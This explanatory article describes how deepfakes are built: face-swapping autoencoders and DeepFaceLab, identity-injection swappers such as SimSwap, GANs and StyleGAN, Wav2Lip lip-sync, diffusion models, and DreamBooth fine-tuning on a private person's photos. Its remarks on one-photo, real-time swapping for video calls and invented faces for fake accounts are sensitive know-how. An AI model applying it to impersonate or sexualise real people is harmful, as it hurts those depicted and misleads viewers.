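# How deepfakes are made: autoencoders, GANs, diffusion models and voice cloning

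## What deepfakes are and how face swapping works

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that a machine-learning model has made or altered so that it passes for a real one. The word began as the username of a Reddit member who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. He first posted them in late 2017, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. *Facke*, a survey of face-swapping models (Jiang and Dong, 2022), dates the first prototype of the Faceswap software to the same year. By mid-January 2018, members of Reddit's deepfake forums had built FakeApp, a user-friendly program for making deepfakes.

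The term now covers several kinds of forgery. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head in existing footage. Reenactment keeps the face but replaces its movements with ones copied from a video of someone else. Lip-sync fits the mouth to new speech. *Deepfake Generation and Detection* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as part of talking-face generation. A model can also generate the face of a nonexistent person, or clone a voice to say words its owner never said.

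Nearly all of these methods use neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means feeding it examples, measuring how wrong its output is with a single number called the loss, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Many deepfake networks have two halves, an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called the latent code and a decoder that rebuilds a picture from that list. Today a developer usually does one long round of training on many people, called pretraining, and a user may add a short extra round on one face or voice, called fine-tuning. In the original face-swapping method, the user did nearly all of this training, producing a model for two particular people.

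### One encoder, two decoders

Call the person to be imitated A and the person in the footage B. The method needs many pictures of each, but A and B need not make the same expressions. It uses one encoder, E, for both people and two decoders, D_A and D_B. A's pictures go through E and D_A, B's pictures go through E and D_B, and in both cases the output should match the input. Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors:

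loss = average of ‖x − D_A(E(x))‖ over A's pictures + average of ‖x − D_B(E(x))‖ over B's pictures

The swap happens after training, when the user passes a frame of B through the encoder and then through A's decoder instead of B's, computing D_A(E(x)). The output shows A's face with B's expression.

This works because the latent code is too small to hold a copy of the picture. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels holds 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. If the latent code has 512 numbers, there is only one for every 96 values in the picture. A's decoder only ever draws A, so its weights can store the shape of A's nose and the colour of A's eyes instead of the code. The code has to carry what changes from one picture of A to the next, such as the angle of the head, the opening of the mouth, the gaze and the light.

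Suppose that one number in the code rises from 0 to 1 as the mouth opens, and another runs from −1 to 1 as the head turns from left to right. Real codes spread this information over many numbers. A frame of B with the mouth half open and the head turned slightly to the right gives 0.5 and 0.3. From these numbers, B's decoder would draw B with that expression and head position, and A's decoder draws A with the same ones. This works because the shared encoder measures both faces in the same way. With two separate encoders, the number that tracks the mouth in A's code might track the head in B's, and A's decoder could not produce a sensible face from B's code.

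The separation is not clean. Nothing in the loss forces identity out of the code, and Renwang Chen and colleagues point out in *SimSwap* (2021), which presents a later swapping method, that the encoder's output still mixes identity with everything else. Training helps with this because the software distorts each picture before encoding it, and the decoder has to restore the undistorted original. At swap time, B's face goes through A's decoder like another distorted picture of A and comes out as A's face. The method should therefore fail if B looks sharply upward and A never does so in the training pictures, because A's decoder has not learned to produce that pose.

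### The whole pipeline: DeepFaceLab

The networks handle only the middle of the process. DeepFaceLab, an open-source program from 2018, became one of the best-known tools for the rest. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe its three stages in *DeepFaceLab*.

In the first step, extraction, the software finds the face in every frame, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and rotates, scales and shifts each face until its landmarks fit a standard template. It can also smooth the landmarks over neighbouring frames, since jitter would show up in the finished video. A segmentation network then marks hands, hair or glasses that cover part of the face. Where the automatic masks fail, users can manually label a few frames and use them to train a masking model.

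Training then minimizes a loss that combines two measures of error. Squared pixel error gives clearer pictures, while structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns, produces a passable face sooner. Users can give the eyes more weight than the cheeks in the loss.

DeepFaceLab offers two layouts for the networks. The simpler one, DF, is the 2017 design with an extra shared block, called Inter, between the encoder and the two decoders. Petrov and colleagues found that DF swaps faces but does not carry over enough from B's footage, particularly the lighting. This may be because A's decoder is trained only on A's pictures. If those were taken in an evenly lit studio and B was filmed under a street lamp, the decoder has had no training in generating a face lit from above.

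The second layout, LIAE, uses a single decoder for both people and two Inter blocks. One block, InterAB, processes pictures of both A and B, and the other, InterB, processes only B's. The decoder receives a code in two halves. For a picture of B, one half comes from InterAB and the other from InterB; for a picture of A, the output of InterAB fills both. The decoder therefore draws faces in B's lighting throughout training, and the second half of the code determines whose face it draws. To make the swap, the software runs B's frame through InterAB only and uses the output for both halves of the code. The decoder has learned to draw A's face from codes arranged this way, so it draws A with the pose and lighting of B's frame.

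In the developers' tests, the average head pose error fell from 1.12 with DF to 0.91 with LIAE, and structural similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The variation within each test was larger than either gain. Neither figure measures lighting directly, so the claim about lighting is based mostly on the design and on what the developers saw.

The last stage, conversion, puts the new face back into the frame. The software reverses the alignment from the first stage, shifts the face's colours toward those of the footage, and blends the edge so that no seam shows. Another network then sharpens the result, because the decoder's faces tend to come out smooth, without moles or wrinkles. This smoothness comes from training the decoder to minimise average error. When the code does not contain a wrinkle's exact position, a blur across all the likely places produces less error than a crisp line in the wrong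 one.

### From a pair of people to a single photo

A model of this kind can swap only the two faces it was trained on. Swapping any of ten people with any other would require 45 models, one for each pair. The solution was to supply A's identity as an input instead of storing it in the decoder's weights.

Face-recognition networks already produced a suitable input, the identity embedding, which is a list of numbers computed from a photo and similar for all photos of one person. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 for unrelated faces. According to *NullSwap* (2025), a paper on protecting photos against face swapping, the popular approach for arbitrary faces is to extract this embedding from A's photo and inject it into a network that redraws B. The paper singles out SimSwap (2020)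 as the milestone.

SimSwap's encoder turns a frame of B into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern in the picture. A series of blocks then adjusts every map f with the help of A's embedding v:

new f = scale(v) × (f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f) + shift(v)

The operation replaces each map's average and spread with values computed from A's embedding. Each pattern remains strong or weak in the same parts of the picture, so the layout of B's expression can survive, but the pattern's overall strength now depends on A. A decoder turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

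Such a network is hard to train because no photo exists of A making B's exact expression in B's surroundings, so the output can't be compared with a correct answer. Jiang and Dong, who rebuilt SimSwap for their survey, explain that it gets around this by alternating between two kinds of training batch. In one, A and B are the same picture, so the output should equal the input and a reconstruction loss can measure the error. In the other, they are different people, and training relies mainly on an identity loss, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the output and of A's photo. A similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.2. A second network, trained to distinguish real faces from generated ones, penalises unnatural results. SimSwap also uses this network's deeper layers to compare the output with B's frame, which preserves pose and expression while letting the fine texture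 of the skin change.

Once the developer has done this pretraining, a user needs only one photo of A and no further training, which researchers call zero-shot use. Jiang and Dong found a weakness in this approach: the recognition network did not give close enough embeddings to different photos of the same person, so a trace of the particular photo carries over along with the identity. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, notes that methods like SimSwap also often leave the outline of the face misaligned.

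### Which methods swap best

The same survey introduced a benchmark, CASIA FaceSwapping. Earlier comparisons mostly used videos from research on detecting deepfakes, where one person may appear under several labels. In one popular collection, three videos with different labels all show Barack Obama. Li and colleagues recorded two 4K videos of each of 1,291 people, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, African and Caucasian subjects. They then ran 14 face-swapping methods using publicly available pretrained models. Their "normal" protocol consists of 4,500 pairs of people from the same ethnic group, filmed without large changes of pose, expression or lighting.

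Identity retrieval is the main score for likeness. A recognition network computes the embedding of each swapped face and looks for the closest match among all the photos used as sources; the score is the share of cases in which the match is the right person. Identity similarity is the cosine itself. Pose error and expression error measure how far the result departs from B's frame. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the generated pictures as a set are from real ones, and lower is better. Five of the 14 methods under the normal protocol:

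| Method | Type | Identity retrieval | Identity similarity | Pose error | Expression error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | GAN | 96.92% | 0.73 | 2.84 | 2.64 | 30.50 |
| Face-Adapter (2024) | diffusion | 95.49% | 0.66 | 4.38 | 2.95 | 23.83 |
| SimSwap (2020) | GAN | 90.00% | 0.61 | 2.14 | 2.43 | 21.75 |
| FSGAN (2019) | GAN | 65.08% | 0.50 | 3.34 | 2.35 | 56.23 |
| DiffSwap (2023) | diffusion | 15.64% | 0.32 | 3.67 | 2.88 | 96.55 |

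A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that learns to detect the fakes, as SimSwap does. A diffusion model, a newer type, starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

The age of a model family is a poor guide to how well a particular method works, although each new family is often said to beat the last. Li and colleagues introduce diffusion as the state of the art in realism and identity, but the two diffusion methods they tested sit near opposite ends of the table, 80 percentage points apart on identity retrieval. SimSwap beats DiffSwap on all five measures despite being three years older. GANs vary just as widely, and one built on the StyleGAN image generator, FSLSD, scored 15.52%. Two diffusion methods are too few to judge a family by, and the benchmark left out the video diffusion models of 2025 and 2026.

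The winner is also hard to learn from because InSwapper, the well-known face-swapping model from the open-source face-analysis project InsightFace, has no public description of its design or training, according to *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own tests on film footage, Face-Adapter reached an identity similarity of only 0.129, against 0.66 in the CASIA benchmark. The two tests used different recognition networks and footage, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large means a ranking from one set of videos may not hold on another.

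No method in the table leads on every measure, partly because the same pixels around the eyes and mouth show both who someone is and what they are feeling. A program that returned B's frame untouched would have no pose or expression error, but its identity score would be close to zero. A program that pasted A's passport photo over B's face would score well on identity but poorly on pose and expression. Any real method lies between these extremes. Jiang and Dong ran into a version of the second problem when they trained a swapper on the identity loss without the network that spots fakes. It produced complete, front-facing faces whichever way B's head was turned, because those got the best identity scores.

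Luo and colleagues measured this trade-off directly on StreamingSwap, their own diffusion-type video swapper. When they removed the part of the loss that rewards identity, similarity to A fell from 0.573 to 0.241, while expression error improved from 2.526 to 2.014 and pose error also improved. Their explanation is that a swap changes so little of the picture that plain reconstruction error barely depends on whose face it shows. Mild blurring, which leaves a person recognisable, produced about as much reconstruction error as a visible change of identity.

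### Target data, hardware and time

Face swapping requires much less data than it did in 2018. Target data, meaning photos or recordings of the person to be imitated, used to be the first obstacle. DeepFaceLab needs two videos, one of A and one of B, though Petrov and colleagues recommend more where possible. The program accepts up to about 100,000 images. SimSwap and its successors need only one photo of A.

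Users once had to train a face-swapping model for days, and now they don't have to train one at all. According to *MesoNet* (2018), an early paper on detecting deepfakes, a realistic result took several days of training on conventional processors. Two years later, Petrov and colleagues trained their test models in about three hours on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for gamers, and reported that a machine with 2 GB of graphics memory could complete a project. However, they had set the three-hour limit for a comparison, and the models produced faces of only 96 by 96 pixels. Film-quality work took larger models and more data.

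Pretrained face swappers shifted the heavy computing from the user to the developer, and some are small enough to run on a phone. The network in *MobileFaceSwap* (2022) has about 0.5 million weights and needs about 330 million arithmetic operations per 224-by-224-pixel frame.

Live swapping is now possible on one consumer graphics card. Luo and colleagues measured InSwapper at 28.6 frames a second on an RTX 4090, with a delay of 0.05 seconds. DreamID-V, a large video diffusion model from 2026, ran at 1.8 frames a second with a delay of 45 seconds. Luo's team built StreamingSwap from DreamID-V. It runs at 21.2 frames a second with a delay of 1.8 seconds, and it stayed stable on videos of up to ten minutes. Most of the speedup came from computing only the region around the face and removing the noise in 4 steps, where an earlier version of the same model took 25.

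Luo and colleagues used the older model, InSwapper, to help train the newer one, StreamingSwap. They used InSwapper to put strangers' faces into real clips, then trained StreamingSwap to restore the original faces, so the correct output was always real footage. Training took four H100 data-centre processors and drew on a collection of 1,000 hours of video, but the user still supplies only one photo.

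StreamingSwap follows B's lighting and head pose more closely than InSwapper, which handles each frame separately and so can flicker. InSwapper still gives the better likeness, with an identity similarity of 0.735 compared with 0.577 for StreamingSwap. Its short delay also matters for live use, because a lag of 1.8 seconds is tolerable in a one-way broadcast but awkward in a video call.

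## How GANs invent faces and match lips to speech

A GAN can make a face from random numbers alone, whereas the face swappers in the previous section start from pictures of a real person. The GAN's generator is trained to fool a second network, the discriminator. Blur makes a fake easy for the discriminator to detect, so the generator's faces tend to be sharper than those from a decoder trained to minimise average error.

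### The 2014 game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, V:

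V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training adjusts D to maximize V and G to minimize it. Mathematicians call this a minimax game and write it as min_G max_D V(D, G). V reaches its maximum of 0 when D gives every real image a 1 and every fake a 0.

Training alternates between the two networks. In each round, the software generates a batch of fakes, takes a batch of real images, and changes D's weights slightly to raise V. It then generates new fakes and changes G's weights slightly to lower V. The method allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which requires the least computation. The generator never receives real photos, and its training signal comes only through the discriminator. The software calculates how a small change in each pixel of a fake would change D's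 output, and from that how to change G's weights.

For a fixed generator, there is a formula for the best possible discriminator. Let p_data(x) be how common an image x is among real images and p_g(x) how common it is among fakes. That image contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and setting the derivative to zero gives the maximum:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose matching earrings appear in 8% of real portraits but only 2% of generated ones, and the portraits offer no other clue. The discriminator's best output for a portrait with matching earrings is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. The generator can lower V by drawing matching earrings more often. Once they appear in 8% of the fakes too, the formula gives 0.5 and the earrings no longer help distinguish real portraits from generated ones.

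The same holds for whole images. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. V is therefore lowest when the fakes have the same distribution as the real images, and at that point D* is 1/2 everywhere. An output of 1/2 everywhere shows that the distributions match only when the discriminator is the best possible, since a poor one might output 1/2 for any image. The proof that training reaches this point assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, neither of which is true in practice.

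### Vanishing gradients and mode collapse

Early in training, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve. For a fake with D = 0.01, a small rise in the discriminator's raw score (the number it converts into a probability) changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times that rise. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed this by training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which changes by 0.99 times the rise for the same fake, a signal 99 times as strong. The equilibrium of the game between the two networks stays the same.

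Mode collapse was harder to fix. If G trains too long without an update to D, it can map many different values of z to the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues called this failure "the Helvetica scenario". A face generator in this state might produce convincing portraits of only a handful of people.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues trace the problem to the loss in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025). The original loss only requires D to separate real images from fakes, so a single boundary between them may be enough, and the generator can do well by moving all its fakes just past it. Their model, R3GAN, uses an older alternative that scores each fake relative to a real image, which in effect keeps a boundary around every real example. They tested both losses on a set of images with 1,000 equally common combinations of handwritten digits, using the same small network and stabilising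 penalties. The generator produced 693 of the combinations with the original loss and all 1,000 with the relative loss. DCGAN, an early design from 2015, produced only 99.

### StyleGAN

The 2014 experiments used small images. Four years later, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, described StyleGAN, which generates portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The three worked at the chip maker Nvidia. They left the discriminator alone and rebuilt the generator, which works in four steps:

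1. A mapping network of eight layers turns z, a list of 512 random numbers, into another list of 512 numbers called w.
2. Image generation starts from a small grid of numbers, 4 by 4 positions deep in 512 feature maps. The network learns this grid during training, and it is the same for every face.
3. The grid passes through 18 layers, two at each size from 4 by 4 up to 1,024 by 1,024. After each layer, the network resets the average and spread of every feature map, as SimSwap does, but to values computed from w. These values are the layer's "style".
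4. Each layer also receives fresh random noise, one value per pixel.

The mapping network is there because z has to follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and nearly every draw from it must give a plausible face. Suppose the training photos include no long-haired men. If one direction in z controlled hair length and another controlled sex, some draws would produce long-haired men. To avoid this, the generator has to distort the relationship between z and the image, which tangles the two attributes. The values of w do not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the network can keep attributes more separate there.

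To find out what each layer controls, Karras and colleagues generated two faces and copied some styles from one to the other. Coarse styles, from the layers up to 8 by 8, carried over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. Middle styles, at 16 by 16 and 32 by 32, changed smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Fine styles, from 64 by 64 upwards, mainly changed the colours and the finest texture. The noise determines details such as where individual hairs fall, and without it the pictures look like paintings.

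Nvidia's team trained the model on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits they collected from the photo site Flickr. The model's FID on this set, which measures distance from real images, was 4.40, down from 8.04 for the team's previous design. Longer training, a different loss and better-tuned settings accounted for about three quarters of that drop, lowering the score to 5.25 before the team added any styles. The style design accounted for the rest, but its larger contribution may be the control it gives over the picture.

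### Faces of nobody

In February 2019, soon after Nvidia released StyleGAN, the software engineer Phillip Wang used its trained face model to run a website called This Person Does Not Exist. Each reload showed another face. He paid for the site himself to "raise some public awareness for this technology", as PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) quotes him. According to CNN's *Why websites are churning out fake images of people (and cats)*, the server made a new face every two seconds, and about 8 million people visited within weeks. Many faces had flaws, such as crooked teeth, a single earring or smeared clothing.

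These faces depict nobody because the only input is random numbers. The weights hold patterns learned from all 70,000 photos, and each new z combines those patterns differently. A generated face can still resemble a real person by chance, or because the model has copied a training photo too closely. Goodfellow and colleagues checked for copying in 2014 by printing the nearest training example beside some of their samples.

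An invented face suits a fake social media account because there is no source photo for a suspicious reader to find. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested how well 283 super-recognisers, people with exceptional scores on face-recognition tests, and 381 ordinary viewers could spot such faces. They used 80 real faces from FFHQ and 80 generated by StyleGAN3, a 2021 successor to StyleGAN. Some participants saw one face at a time and had ten seconds to call it real or not real. Others saw a real and a generated face side by side and picked the fake.

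Separate groups did the same tasks after about five minutes of training. The training showed flaws in sample fakes, such as a tooth in the exact centre of the mouth or an odd hairline, and included some practice with feedback.

| Group | Single faces: fakes caught, untrained | Single faces: fakes caught, trained | Pairs: correct, untrained | Pairs: correct, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 54% | 64% |
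| Ordinary viewers | 31% | 51% | 42% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50% on the pairs, so untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance. They tended to judge the generated face more real than the real one. One proposed explanation is that GAN faces look more average and therefore more familiar. The single-face figures are harder to interpret, because someone who called every face fake would catch 100% of the fakes. After Gray and colleagues corrected for false alarms, the pattern was the same as for the pairs. Training lifted super-recognisers from chance to clearly above it, and ordinary viewers from below chance to chance.

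The trained and untrained participants were different people, so the gain is a difference between groups. The trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower on some of the screening tests, so they probably weren't just better at faces to begin with. A bigger limitation is that the training depends on visible flaws, which newer generators may not leave. The team has not yet tested whether the effect lasts. All the fakes came from one GAN, so the results may not apply to faces made by diffusion models.

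### Matching lips to speech

Lip-sync starts from footage of a real person and changes only the mouth. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020) introduced Wav2Lip, which does this for any speaker and any recording without further training.

The generator receives a short piece of speech and two pictures of the face. One has its lower half blanked out, so it shows the angle of the head but not the mouth. The other, the reference, shows what the person looks like. During training, the reference comes from another moment in the same video, so the generator cannot copy the correct lip shape from it. After training, the current frame serves as the reference. One encoder processes the pictures and another the speech, and a decoder draws the whole face with a new mouth. The software then pastes the face back into the frame, which is easier because the head has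 not moved.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, with most of the weight on the first:

loss = a × reconstruction error + b × sync loss + c × realism loss

Reconstruction error compares the output with the real frame, pixel by pixel. It measures lip movement poorly because the mouth accounts for less than 4% of the error. Prajwal and colleagues observed that a network trained this way began to shape the lips only about halfway through training, after it had learned to redraw the rest of the face.

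An earlier model, LipGAN, had therefore added a discriminator that checked whether lips and sound matched, but it was right only 56% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. Wav2Lip replaced it with a modified version of SyncNet that was right 91% of the time. SyncNet, a network from 2016, learns from real videos, some with the correct sound and some with sound from another moment. The modified version takes the lower half of the face in five consecutive frames, computes one embedding for the frames and one for the speech, and treats their cosine similarity as the probability that they match. The sync loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and 0.5 gives 0.69.

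The expert's weights stay frozen while the generator trains, unlike those of the discriminator in a usual GAN. When Prajwal and colleagues continued to train the expert on generated faces, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 73.6%. Generated faces contain visual flaws, and a discriminator can learn to detect those instead of comparing lips with sound. It then accepts real footage with the wrong soundtrack, because the footage has no such flaws. A frozen version that used a single frame was also less accurate, at 79.3%, perhaps because closed lips fit "p", "b", "m" and silence equally well.

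The sync loss produced accurate lip shapes but sometimes left the mouth slightly blurry. The team added another discriminator for image quality, and this is the only one that trains against the generator in the usual way. Visual flaws are exactly what it should detect, so training it on generated faces does no harm. It improved FID from 4.89 to 4.45 on LRS2, a standard collection of talking-face videos, at a small cost in sync:

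| Video (LRS2) | Sync distance (lower is better) | Sync confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LipGAN | 10.33 | 3.20 |
| Wav2Lip | 6.39 | 7.79 |
| Wav2Lip with image-quality discriminator | 6.47 | 7.78 |
| Real video | 6.74 | 7.84 |

Wav2Lip has a better sync distance than real video, but the test probably favours it, because the scores come from the original SyncNet and the generator was trained against a closely related network. Its lip movements are very unlikely to be more accurate than real ones.

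Human raters judged Wav2Lip to be further from real footage. Fourteen people scored lip-sync on a five-point scale. On dubbed clips, they gave Wav2Lip 4.13 without the image-quality discriminator and 4.08 with it, compared with 4.83 for untouched real videos. With computer-generated speech, the scores fell to 3.98 and 3.85. One of the two Wav2Lip versions still won more than 90% of the votes for the most appealing video, against LipGAN, an older model and the out-of-sync original. That margin is large, though with only fourteen raters, small differences don't mean much.

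### Where GANs stand now

GANs are no longer the leading method for generating images. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, call diffusion and flow matching, a closely related technique, the "now dominant frameworks". GANs still have one practical advantage, speed, because they produce an image in a single pass through the network, while a standard diffusion model needs many.

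R3GAN showed that the gap in quality was partly due to outdated networks and losses. On FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels, Huang and colleagues reported an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 (2020) and 4.98 for a diffusion model that took 200 passes. These scores are not comparable with the original StyleGAN's 4.40, which was for much larger images. Unlike StyleGAN, R3GAN is poorly suited to editing faces, because it has no style controls and no easy way to find the latent code that reproduces a given photo.

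More recent progress has been on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reached an FID of 2.18 in one pass by building a GAN from transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, lowered that to 1.56. They noticed that GANs of this kind draw a picture at several sizes and the discriminator checks each size separately, so the small version and the final one could develop into different pictures. They added a penalty for differences between the two. The best diffusion model in their comparison scored 1.13, but it took hundreds of passes.

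Single-pass generation no longer requires a GAN. Park and colleagues first trained a network to remove a fixed amount of noise from images, then trained it to match the overall statistics of real images, without a discriminator. The network scored 1.19 on ImageNet in one pass. None of these ImageNet results measures performance on faces, and GANs still do well in some face tasks. A GAN achieved the best likeness in the CASIA face-swapping benchmark.

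### Target data, hardware and time

StyleGAN doesn't imitate a particular person, so it needs no photos of a target, but its developers trained it on 70,000 photos of people. Training took about a week on eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors of the time. R3GAN's face model took roughly three weeks on eight A6000 workstation cards, for pictures with one sixteenth as many pixels. Users of a trained model need neither the photos nor the training hardware, and visitors to Wang's site needed only a browser.

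In about three years, lip-sync systems went from needing hours of training video of the target speaker to needing none. Prajwal and colleagues describe systems from 2017 that learned to animate Barack Obama and typically needed a few hours of video of him. A 2019 system for editing what someone says on film needed an hour per speaker, and another from the end of that year needed about five minutes. LipGAN and one earlier model needed no training video of the speaker, but they worked well only on still images. Wav2Lip, which also needed none, worked well on ordinary moving video.

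As in face swapping, making the person's appearance an input to the network removed the need to train it on each new person. Wav2Lip was trained on about 29 hours of video of many speakers, and a user supplies only the clip to be altered and the new speech.

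## How diffusion models make images and video

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise step by step. Its network learns to do this by predicting the noise that has been mixed into real pictures.

### Learning to remove noise

The idea dates from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to show that it could produce high-quality pictures. Their noising formula is:

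x_t = √a_t × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × e

Here x_0 is the original picture, e is random noise of the same size, and a_t is the share of the signal left after t steps. With the settings Ho and colleagues chose, a_t falls from 0.9999 at the first step to about 0.08 at step 500 and 0.00004 at step 1,000, by which point nothing recognisable remains.

Suppose a_t is 0.64, so that the formula multiplies the picture by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. A pixel of value 0.5 with noise of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network correctly predicts the noise of −1, reversing the formula recovers the pixel's original value, (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

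In each round of training, the software picks a picture, a step number and some noise at random, mixes them, and gives the network the result along with the step number. The loss is the squared error of the network's guess:

loss = average of ‖e − predicted noise‖²

A version of this loss derived from probability theory weights each noise level differently. Ho and colleagues got better pictures by dropping the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photos, FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17. The unweighted loss emphasizes nearly clean pictures less, so training concentrates on the harder ones.

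To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise at step 1,000 and works backwards. It can't jump straight to the answer, because almost any picture could lie behind that much noise, and the network's best guess is a blurry average of them all. Instead, the software removes a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result and runs the network again:

x_(t−1) = (x_t − b_t / √(1 − a_t) × predicted noise) / √(1 − b_t) + a little fresh noise

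The number b_t is the share of noise that step t added on the way up. The last step leaves out the fresh noise.

Large features appear before details. Ho and colleagues showed this by stopping the generation of a face partway and finishing it several times with different noise. Faces finished from the same picture at step 750 shared features such as pose, expression, hair colour and glasses, even though a_t is only about 0.003 at that step and the picture looks like pure noise.

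### Steadier than a GAN, but slower

The software added the noise itself, so it has a correct answer for every training example. A GAN's generator has no fixed target, because the discriminator that judges it keeps changing. Drawing only a handful of faces would also do little to lower a diffusion model's loss, which covers every picture in the training set. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write that diffusion models do not suffer from mode collapse or the instabilities of GANs. This is slightly too strong, because Ho and colleagues found training unstable when the network also had to learn how much fresh noise to add.

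Generating images this way is slow because each of the 1,000 steps is a full pass through the network. A batch of 128 images of 256 by 256 pixels took Ho's team 300 seconds on hardware comparable to eight V100 processors. Their best model also did worse than a GAN on images of bedrooms, with an FID of 4.90 compared with 2.65 for StyleGAN (lower is better). Later sampling methods take far fewer steps, and the StreamingSwap face swapper needs only four.

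### Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion

Most of the data in a digital picture describes detail too fine for anyone to notice, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. Rombach and colleagues estimated that a leading model of this kind would take about five days to make 50,000 pictures on one A100, a data-centre processor. Their solution, latent diffusion, shrinks the picture before the diffusion model works on it.

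An autoencoder shrinks each image to a latent code, a small grid that preserves the picture's layout, so the top left of the grid corresponds to the top left of the scene. Minimising average error alone produces blur, so Rombach and colleagues also trained the autoencoder against a discriminator that checks small patches, a technique borrowed from GANs. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from these codes. Once it has generated a code, the autoencoder's decoder turns it into pixels in a single pass.

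Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 with weights anyone could download, works this way. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder divides height and width by eight and stores four numbers at each position. A picture of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values becomes a code of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, 48 times fewer. The compression loses some detail, and according to the card, the model may not draw faces properly. An eye 16 pixels wide spans only two positions in the code, which may be part of the reason.

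Pretraining still took a lot of computing. CompVis reports using 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 A100 GPUs, or about 24 days if all of them ran the whole time.

### How text steers the picture

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a series of vectors, roughly one per word. The denoising network consults them through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each position in the picture produces a query vector Q, and each word produces a key K and a value V:

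output = softmax(Q · K / √d) × V

The dot product Q · K scores how relevant a word is to that position, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For the prompt "a woman in a red hat", the weights for a position near the top of the head might be 0.6 for "hat", 0.3 for "red" and very little for the rest. The word values are then blended in those proportions and passed to that position. This happens in several layers of the network at every denoising step.

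Cross-attention alone often follows a prompt too loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the words. In the later training rounds of Stable Diffusion's first version, CompVis removed the caption from 10% of the examples, so the network also learned to predict noise without one. During generation, the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

guided noise = prediction without text + s × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

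If the model predicts 0.4 for some value without the text and 0.5 with it, a scale s of 5 gives 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.9. CompVis tested scales from 1.5 to 8. Guidance roughly doubles the computation because each step needs two predictions.

### Teaching a general model one face

A pretrained model may be able to draw a film star, because the star's name appears in many captions, but it has no word for a private person. *DreamBooth* (2022) introduced a way to add one. As the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes it, the method fine-tunes the model on about three to five images of a subject, each captioned with a unique identifier and an ordinary noun, such as "A [V] dog". The loss is still the error in the predicted noise, so the model gradually learns to associate the identifier with that subject's appearance.

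With so few pictures, the model can forget what it knew. *The Big Data Myth* (2023), a paper on generating training data, gives the example of a model that learns to draw one person and loses the general concept of a person. DreamBooth counters this by adding a second term to the loss, which measures the error on ordinary pictures of the same class:

loss = noise error on the subject + λ × noise error on the class

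The number λ sets the balance between learning the new face and remembering everyone else's.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, offered a cheaper way for language models, and image models soon adopted it. The original weights W stay frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W:

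new W = W + B × A

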